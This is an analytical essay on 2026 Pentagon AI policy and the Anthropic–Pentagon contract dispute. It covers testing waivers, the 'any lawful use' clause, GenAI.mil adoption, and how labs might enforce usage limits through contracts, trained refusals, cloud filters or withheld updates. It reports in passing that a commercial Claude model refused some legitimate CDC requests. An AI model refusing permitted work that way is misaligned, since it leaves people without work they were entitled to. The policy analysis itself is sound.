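The clause doesn't cancel Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon rather than its suppliers. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the department's preference for human control, but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. A secretary can revise a directive alone but needs a company's agreement to change that company's terms. The clause removes the limits in those terms, which were the only limits on use that neither the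 Pentagon nor Congress had written.

It also applies only to future contracts. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who studied how the services buy AI, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that older contracts may still restrict a model to particular programs or users, and that lawyers may have to review them one by one.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The board belongs to the office of the research undersecretary, Emil Michael. The board can waive any "non-statutory" requirement and send other obstacles up to the deputy secretary. These requirements come from the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals. Only Congress can remove a statutory requirement, which is one it has written into law.

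Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 is an example of a statutory safeguard, and the board has no power over it. According to Courtney, it required the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models across the department. The team must produce a framework by June 2027 with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use.

The board can waive the testing rules in the Pentagon's 2024 AI manual because they are the department's own policy. One important safeguard in the manual requires testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well because it had already seen the test images, and then fail on new ones. Hegseth listed no exceptions to the board's power, so on paper it extends even to the senior reviews of autonomous weapons.

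Some safeguards rest partly on law and partly on department policy. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, but department policy sets many of the steps for an "authority to operate", the formal decision that software is secure enough for a particular network. The board could remove some of those steps, but not the legal duty to protect the network.

Writing a safeguard into law has not been enough to make the Pentagon carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in August, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that the Pentagon had missed Congress's deadlines for creating the assessment team, a sandbox for testing AI and a subcommittee on AI governance, and that none of them existed yet. The board could not have waived these requirements, but missing the deadlines had the same effect as a waiver. In Feaver's terms, officials appear to have been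 shirking toward Congress while working hard to carry out the president's wishes.

### The president's memorandum

Trump's order is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four pillars:

- Adoption means removing "unnecessary barriers" and making the most advanced models available "without delay". Trump set no 30-day limit.
- Adaptation means adjusting commercial and open-source models from many suppliers to government needs.
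- Assurance means testing that systems are reliable and controllable, and making sure no company can disable or materially change one without the government's approval.
- Accountability means keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and privacy law, with commanders and agency heads responsible.

Trump wrote of an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. He defined a chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Companies are not part of that chain, so a lab that could switch off a model during an operation would have power over the military without answering to anyone in it. Even people who like the labs' restrictions could reasonably worry about this. But the wording covers any ability "to prevent use", which could include a contract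 term as well as an off switch.

The memorandum's limits on surveillance are weaker than they sound. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but unlawful surveillance was already illegal, and the executive branch does much of the authorizing. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused Trump of paying "lip service" to civil liberties, and the memorandum's text on surveillance mostly supports that view.

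Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the same memorandum as part of a turn toward caution. Klare is right about testing. In January Hegseth complained of blockers in testing, but in June Trump ordered "rigorous" testing for reliability and security. However, he did not say which office should do the independent checking, and he added no money for it.

Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, when it says the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, when it no longer wants the contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets the provision as aimed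 at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

An agency that still needs such a company can grant it an exception for up to a year. The agency head must report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. Trump also ordered a classified annex by September 3 for "sensitive national security issues". Voters cannot know whether the annex tightens or loosens the public rules.

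As with the board, the strength of a safeguard depends on who wrote it. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a court order to wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, so a president can't repeal it by memorandum. Trump was able to repeal his predecessor's rules on AI in one sentence because a president had issued them.

### What the 2024 memorandum had required

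Those rules were in National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden also wanted faster adoption of frontier AI, but he attached more conditions. Agencies had to monitor and reduce risks such as privacy violations, bias and poor performance. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to lead voluntary testing of frontier models before their public release.

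Biden's companion framework contained the detailed rules. It banned some uses, including unlawfully suppressing free speech and removing people from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators and maintain human oversight. They also had to inventory these uses every year. Officials could waive some of the requirements.

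Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. He gave the White House budget director and a government committee on national security systems 90 days to write a new policy that follows the rules for civilian agencies as closely as possible. Those rules also require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses. The new policy could therefore restore part of what Trump removed, but this time officials below the president would decide how much.

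Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That shift is a problem for Glennon's theory of double government, which predicts that security policy changes little from one administration to the next. The theory fits the underlying goal better. As Defense One noted, Hegseth's AI strategy was the Pentagon's third in four years, and the Biden-era version had also emphasized rapid adoption of commercial frontier models.

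### The AI office loses rank

The office responsible for much of this work had reported directly to the deputy secretary since its creation under Biden. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the office's predecessor, as saying that troops would conclude that AI "isn't a priority".

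Plumb and Horowitz predicted in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the move would create new bureaucratic barriers and make AI look like a research project. Radha Plumb had led the office under Biden, when Horowitz was also at the Pentagon. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed his staff from tasks such as running their own business office.

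A former head of the office opposed its demotion, and a current official defended his superiors' decision. Scholars of bureaucratic politics would have expected both positions, so the results are better evidence than either opinion.

### Two million users

The best result for Mapes's side is GenAI.mil. Hegseth launched it with Google's Gemini on December 9, 2025, and instructed personnel to use it (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It had 80,000 users at launch, 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a top official said that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one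 week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million people it was built for.

These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. Constantin described the 1.5 million as daily users, but other coverage did not. User counts also include people who opened the site once because the secretary told them to. The figure in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) is likely a better guide to how many people depend on the site.

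*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to write reports that lawmakers had demanded. This may be harmless if someone who knows the program checks the draft. But Congress relies on these reports, so submitting a fluent one that nobody has checked would be worse than submitting one late.

Adding other companies' models took much longer. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil "later this month". Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and a version of ChatGPT both arrived on August 31, more than seven months after the speech. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that ChatGPT would arrive two months sooner than it did. Tucker (2026) mentions "months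 of security testing" in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, and problems with the companies or their contracts may also have contributed to the delay. An order from the secretary and a public promise did not get a chatbot through the process in 30 days, even for unclassified work.

### Did orders from above change behavior below?

The 2026 orders had much more effect on steps that needed only a login or a signature than on work that takes trained people and time. Staff used the chatbot, and on May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

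Security authorizations are the clearest example. Courtney found that they routinely took three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Kane and Chaudhry say that a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and they cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait of less than six months. In the Army, approval for the office network also does not carry over to equipment in the field.

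The services also do not have to accept each other's test results. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for turbines on ships. The Navy's testers would start from scratch and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. He found similar gaps in data formats, intellectual property, staff training and security against deliberate attacks on a model. The Barrier Removal Board can help in individual cases, but it cannot make two services label their data the same way.

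Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing publicly about their status. Chaudhry may be inclined to look for failures, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. But Courtney, who supports the push for speed, also concludes that existing processes can't meet the 30-day rule.

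A shortage of people explains these delays at least as well as officials defying the secretary, and appointees caused part of that shortage. The operational testing office has dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list since Hegseth's staff cuts. The Responsible AI team lost staff to the administration's buyout program and its return-to-office order. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the team had filled three of its 10 positions as of February. By then the department had 378 reported uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by Congress's auditors.

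Waiving a test saves time but does not show whether the model works. Courtney suggests a compromise that matches the checks to the risk. Chatbots and administrative tools would get an automated review within 72 hours, and tools such as logistics software would get a 15-day review. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. Most of GenAI.mil could then meet Hegseth's deadline. A targeting model probably could not, and it should not have to.

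### Who decides what "trustworthy" means

Almost everyone in this debate wants AI that the military can trust, but they disagree about whose trust matters. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that what counts as trustworthy depends on which office writes the definition. Engineers would ask for proof that a model resists tampering and passes laboratory tests. Operators would ask whether it is easy to use and still works when communications fail. Lawyers and political appointees would want explanations of its output and a person in the loop, mainly so they can assign blame. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, wants the operators' definition to prevail and would formally require their confidence before an AI system goes into production.

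The operators' experience partly supports him. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected the early version of Maven knew it was useless before anyone in Washington admitted it. But operators are much better at noticing a tool that gets in their way than one that is occasionally and plausibly wrong. If a targeting aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and an analyst learns the true outcome in only 20 cases, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that the analyst never sees an error.

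Operators may also accept lower accuracy in return for speed. Kane and Chaudhry cite 2024 tests in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. The tests took place in the 18th Airborne Corps, one of Maven's most enthusiastic users. Trading accuracy for speed can make sense if people catch the mistakes, but someone other than the user has to measure whether they do. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want independent testers to compare each new version of a model with human analysts. Plummer would also keep technical tests but give them less weight.

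This dispute is a fair test of the bureaucratic politics school, because two months before Hegseth's memo Plummer made specific predictions about what officials would want, based on the offices they held. His predictions did poorly. He expected appointees to ask for explanations and human checks, but Hegseth asked for speed, "objectivity" and freedom from vendors' limits. He expected the research undersecretary's office to insist on technical proof, but that office now runs the board that can waive tests. Krasner's account fits better, since both the secretary and the undersecretary took the position of the president who appointed them.

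Hegseth adopted something like the operators' definition when he tied funding to usage. But if staff use a tool because the secretary told them to, high usage is weak evidence that they trust it.

### Appointees and democratic control

Congress has not voted on the 30-day rule, the "any lawful use" clause or NSPM-11. An elected president and his appointees made these decisions, and it is debatable whether that amounts to democratic control.

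The case that the orders are democratic starts with elections. Voters elected Trump, Trump chose Hegseth, and the Senate confirmed him, though only by 51 to 50. The January memo is public and repeatedly uses the words "I direct", so voters know whom to blame. In a 2001 law review article, before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan argued more generally that presidential control makes agencies more accountable because the public can see who is in charge. Nobody elected the people Hegseth overruled either, including the testers who wanted more time and the executives who wrote the labs' terms of use. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the orders, see problems in leaving such decisions to companies.

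On the other side, the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a president does not gain that power by winning an election. Silence from Congress does not show that it agrees, since a large majority could dislike the policy and still be unable to change it. Overturning the clause against the president's wishes would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Voters also choose a president on many issues at once, and very few can have had AI contracts in mind.

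Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, with a "zone of twilight" where Congress has been silent. He was writing about legal authority, but the same scale works for democratic authority. The "any lawful use" clause falls roughly in the twilight zone, so Trump and Hegseth have a fair claim to speak for the public until Congress decides otherwise. But Congress voted to require the missing assessment team, so an appointee who lets that deadline pass is overriding elected officials.

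The claim in the twilight zone also depends on Congress being able to find out what appointees are doing, which is becoming harder. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked a lab how the Pentagon had tested its model, the appointees it was trying to check could influence which records it received.

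## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply the military's classified networks, on terms that are mostly secret.

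### The July 2025 contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). The labs also agreed to advise the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained by suing. The labs would comment on plans for adopting frontier AI, forecast the risks of their own models and join tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on missions, threats and future plans.

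A company in that position can influence what the military wants as well as what it gets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the outlet that letting labs assess the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

Anthropic already had a separate usage policy for the Pentagon that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of it undisputed. The Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

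### Anthropic's two red lines

The argument began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Senior officials later complained that Anthropic had presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Over several months, Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

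Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained both on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons".

He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values". His main argument was that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives at once. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

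Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. He objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to run them yet, but he did not oppose them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted.

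Better test results could therefore change Anthropic's position on weapons, while its position on surveillance depends more on what the law allows. Both red lines went beyond existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 lets the military field an autonomous weapon after a senior review, and buying the data is legal.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)" or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as DW quoted him. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since Amodei's example was legal. But if the Pentagon wanted neither use, it is unclear why it would not agree to the limits.

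In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official objected that both categories have large gray areas, and that the military can't negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. The objection is reasonable. An agency tracking a foreign spy ring in the United States might need the records of thousands of Americans who had met the ring's members, and it's unclear whether that would count as "mass domestic surveillance."

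### The Maduro raid and the hypothetical missile

The talks soured partly because of two conversations that the sides describe differently. One followed the raid of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The forces reportedly made some use of Claude through Palantir. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude, and had implied disapproval because people were shot. Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

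In court, Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the company also submitted news reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about the operation. So some exchange probably took place, and the disagreement is about what it meant. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the use, which the government does not dispute.

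As far as anyone has reported, the raid crossed neither red line. But Emil Michael, the research undersecretary who led the talks, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Even if he misread the question, a commander has reason to worry about a supplier that might object to a use its contract allows.

The other conversation was about a nuclear attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report, cites a defense official who said Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said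 it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defense.

The official placed the meeting in January, but Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line. They may have been describing the same meeting or two different ones. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

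The scenario does show a problem with the wording. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could cover an interceptor that fires by itself, because it selects and engages a target without a person, even though it only destroys a missile. A written exception for missile defense would have fixed this, and if Anthropic's account is right, the two sides could easily have agreed on one.

### An ultimatum and a refusal

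Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He added that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles.

He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They make more sense as bargaining, since both made refusing worse for Anthropic.

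The Pentagon sent its "best and final offer" the next night, Common Dreams reported, citing CBS News. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language had made "virtually no progress" and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Outsiders can't judge that description without seeing the text.

Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. That night Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to personally control the US military.

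### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

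The formal decision came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received its letter on March 4. The Pentagon relied on two laws, one on national security systems and a broader 2018 law on federal technology purchases. The designation under the narrower law excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems but, unlike Hegseth's post, did not cover contractors' unrelated business.

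On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticizing it in public. Michael might instead have thought that the right contract terms would remove the risk. But the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a risk that signing would not have removed.

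The wider ban made refusal far more expensive for Anthropic than losing the military contract alone. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

### Removal, with exceptions

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove the products from weapons and control software by September 1, when the 180 days would run out. Companies that failed to comply would risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told the contractors to "stand by". A Pentagon official described this as a temporary pause and said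 the order to remove Anthropic was absolute.

The military used Claude in the Iran war during the phase-out period. By August, officials said they had replaced it in close to 100 percent of the military systems that once used the classified version, and had stopped using it in Maven.

But the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had an exception. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the *Times* report, the NSA was using it on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Trump had written of Anthropic's technology in February that "we don't need it", but a recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

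Relations remained poor elsewhere in the Pentagon. Michael said in May that Anthropic could do nothing to regain favor "at the Department of War", and in early September he repeated that it was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. By then one court had struck down the designation under the narrower law, but later that month another court upheld the designation under the 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page listed the lawsuit as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. The exclusion therefore appears to have remained in force going into December.

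### What the other labs signed

OpenAI made its deal for classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also quotes parts of the contract, and most of the quoted limits repeat rules that already bound the Pentagon.

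| Published or reported term | Already a rule? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Yes | Little, since policy does not require a person to approve each shot |
| Testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Yes, when signed | May preserve the 2023 standard after the 2026 update |
| Private information handled under the Fourth Amendment, surveillance laws and Pentagon directives | Yes | A legal violation also breaches the contract |
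| No domestic law enforcement except as existing law permits | Yes | The same |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added March 2) | Only partly | Restricts the use of data the government can legally buy |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement | No | A real limit, if the contract contains it |

The March 2 amendment is the most important addition. It covers the purchased data that worried Amodei, and its published wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also printed, applies to surveillance of Americans in general, not only to mass surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. If an analyst searching purchased phone records for foreign agents also collects data on thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say that the surveillance of Americans was not deliberate. The amendment's first sentence also begins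 "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might take to mean that the sentence forbids only what the law already forbids.

OpenAI maintains that later changes to law or policy won't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The contract gives a date for the directive it cites on testing, which supports OpenAI's reading of that requirement. But the sentence about human control has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that this limit changes whenever policy does.

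An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2026) that the revised deal would bar the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency from using the company's services. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that nobody could confirm this without the full contract, which OpenAI had not released. The bar would also apply only to the agencies, so another office could use OpenAI's services for the same work. A week after the amendment, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of Maven moved from the NGA to an office outside the three agencies.

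Another dispute concerns how often OpenAI's models may refuse military requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase when it appeared in a draft. By both sides' accounts, the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so it at least shows what the department wanted.

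Much less is public about Google's deal. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo News report, describes an agreement that allows lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These exclusions seem to conflict with the "any lawful purpose" standard in other reports, unless they only repeat existing law, as several of OpenAI's do. Two Google DeepMind researchers had resigned by October, which drew new attention to how the company oversees its military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

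xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and signed a deal for classified systems by late February, officials told the *Post*. Its published contract papers contain no section on oversight, and neither do Google's, whereas OpenAI's have one that the government blacked out completely. But the papers for Google and xAI don't yet include their classified deals, so this comparison says little about what those companies eventually accepted.

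OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Both companies want to look like the more responsible supplier, so comparing their claims is less useful than asking how either would know if the military crossed a red line.

### How a lab can enforce a red line

A lab can limit how the military uses its model by writing the limit into the contract, training the model to refuse, running the model on servers where the lab can check requests, or withholding the next version. Anthropic's two red lines for the Pentagon were only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The classified version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had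 used Claude in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know.

Suppose an analyst on a classified network wants to match a million purchased phone records with names and addresses. Anthropic's contract might forbid this, but the company would have almost no chance of detecting it unless someone reported it, which in Feaver's terms is a fire alarm.

Limits trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. But a model has only the information in the request. If the analyst asks it to match two tables and doesn't mention who is in them, the task won't look like surveillance. Training can also block legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for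 Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help arrange a version that suited the agency's work.

The government's concern about trained refusals is serious because, unlike a contract term that both sides can read before signing, a refusal may not appear until a user needs the model. Lawfare describes the government's fear that undisclosed guardrails based on the company's private morality could endanger troops. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, which reduces this risk, but no test can cover every request.

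OpenAI keeps its model in the cloud, runs its own filters and involves cleared employees. The filters might detect a million matched records even if each request looked innocent. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that must keep looking for targets after jamming cuts its link. But a drone with a working link could send images to a model in the cloud and receive an order to strike.

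Filters also create a lot of review work. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 10 cross a red line, and the filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless requests. It would flag about 1,009 requests a day, and fewer than 1 percent of them would be real violations. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a day, or about 11 people with security clearances working full time.

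A lab can also put slower pressure on the Pentagon by withholding updates. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides what goes into the next one. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court treated this as part of the risk because the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Refusing to supply new models hurts the Pentagon only while the lab's models are better than its rivals'.

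| Method | On a classified network | If the Pentagon can switch suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Still binding, but the lab may never learn of a breach | The lab can end the contract, at little cost to the military |
| Trained refusal | Keeps working | The Pentagon can choose a model that refuses less |
| Vendor-run cloud | Works if the Pentagon admits the lab's filters and staff | The Pentagon can prefer labs that do not insist on them |
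| Withheld update | The old model keeps running | A rival provides the next model |

Of the four methods, only trained refusals keep working on a classified network without the Pentagon's cooperation, and none is strong once the military has a good alternative. In February an official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The Pentagon had mostly replaced it within about six months. The switch was probably expensive and inconvenient for many users, but it took away most of Anthropic's bargaining power.

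OpenAI's arrangement may also conflict with NSPM-11, which bars companies from changing a model without the government's approval. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters. If it tightened them to stop a use it considered forbidden, the Pentagon could call that a material change.

### Who has the right to set the limits

The government's case for ignoring a lab's red lines has three steps:

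1. Only officials who answer to voters should decide how the military uses force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. The government may therefore insist that suppliers accept every lawful use.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the principle of civilian control. Amodei stated a version of it, and so did Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, who worried about companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", Fox News reported. In practice, though, "lawful" often means lawful in the view of the executive branch's own lawyers, whose reasoning may be classified. This makes a promise to obey the law less reassuring, because voters may not be able to see how the government interprets it.

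The claim that Anthropic took a decision away from officials was partly true in February. A term in one company's contract does not stop the military from using another product, but Claude was then the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified targeting software. For a few months, Anthropic could therefore come close to vetoing a particular use by refusing to sell Claude for it. Michael later admitted that relying so heavily on one supplier had been the Pentagon's mistake. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, it could use their models for work that Anthropic's terms ruled out.

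If the decision belongs to officials, they may clearly choose a supplier that accepts their terms. It is less clear that they may force a company to remove its limits, and experts disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act could do that. Punishing a company by restricting its other business needs further justification. Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, told the *Post* that the government should respond to the disagreement by canceling the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that companies now risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. The government can reply that canceling one contract would not remove Claude from military software, because contractors also build it in. That supports banning Claude from military systems, but not banning all business with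 Anthropic.

Anthropic's case starts from the right to refuse a sale. If a company can refuse to sell, it should also be able to sell for some purposes and not others. Companies have this right in most circumstances. Anthropic had also stated its limits before the military came to depend on Claude, and the Pentagon was the side that asked to change the terms.

A conditional sale can be at least as disruptive as a refusal. If a company declines at the start, the military can plan to use something else, but a company that sells with conditions may later dispute what they mean while troops are relying on the product. This is why the alleged "call us" remark mattered so much. A fixed rule that both sides understand is compatible with civilian control, whereas a company that approved exceptions during an attack would be making military decisions.

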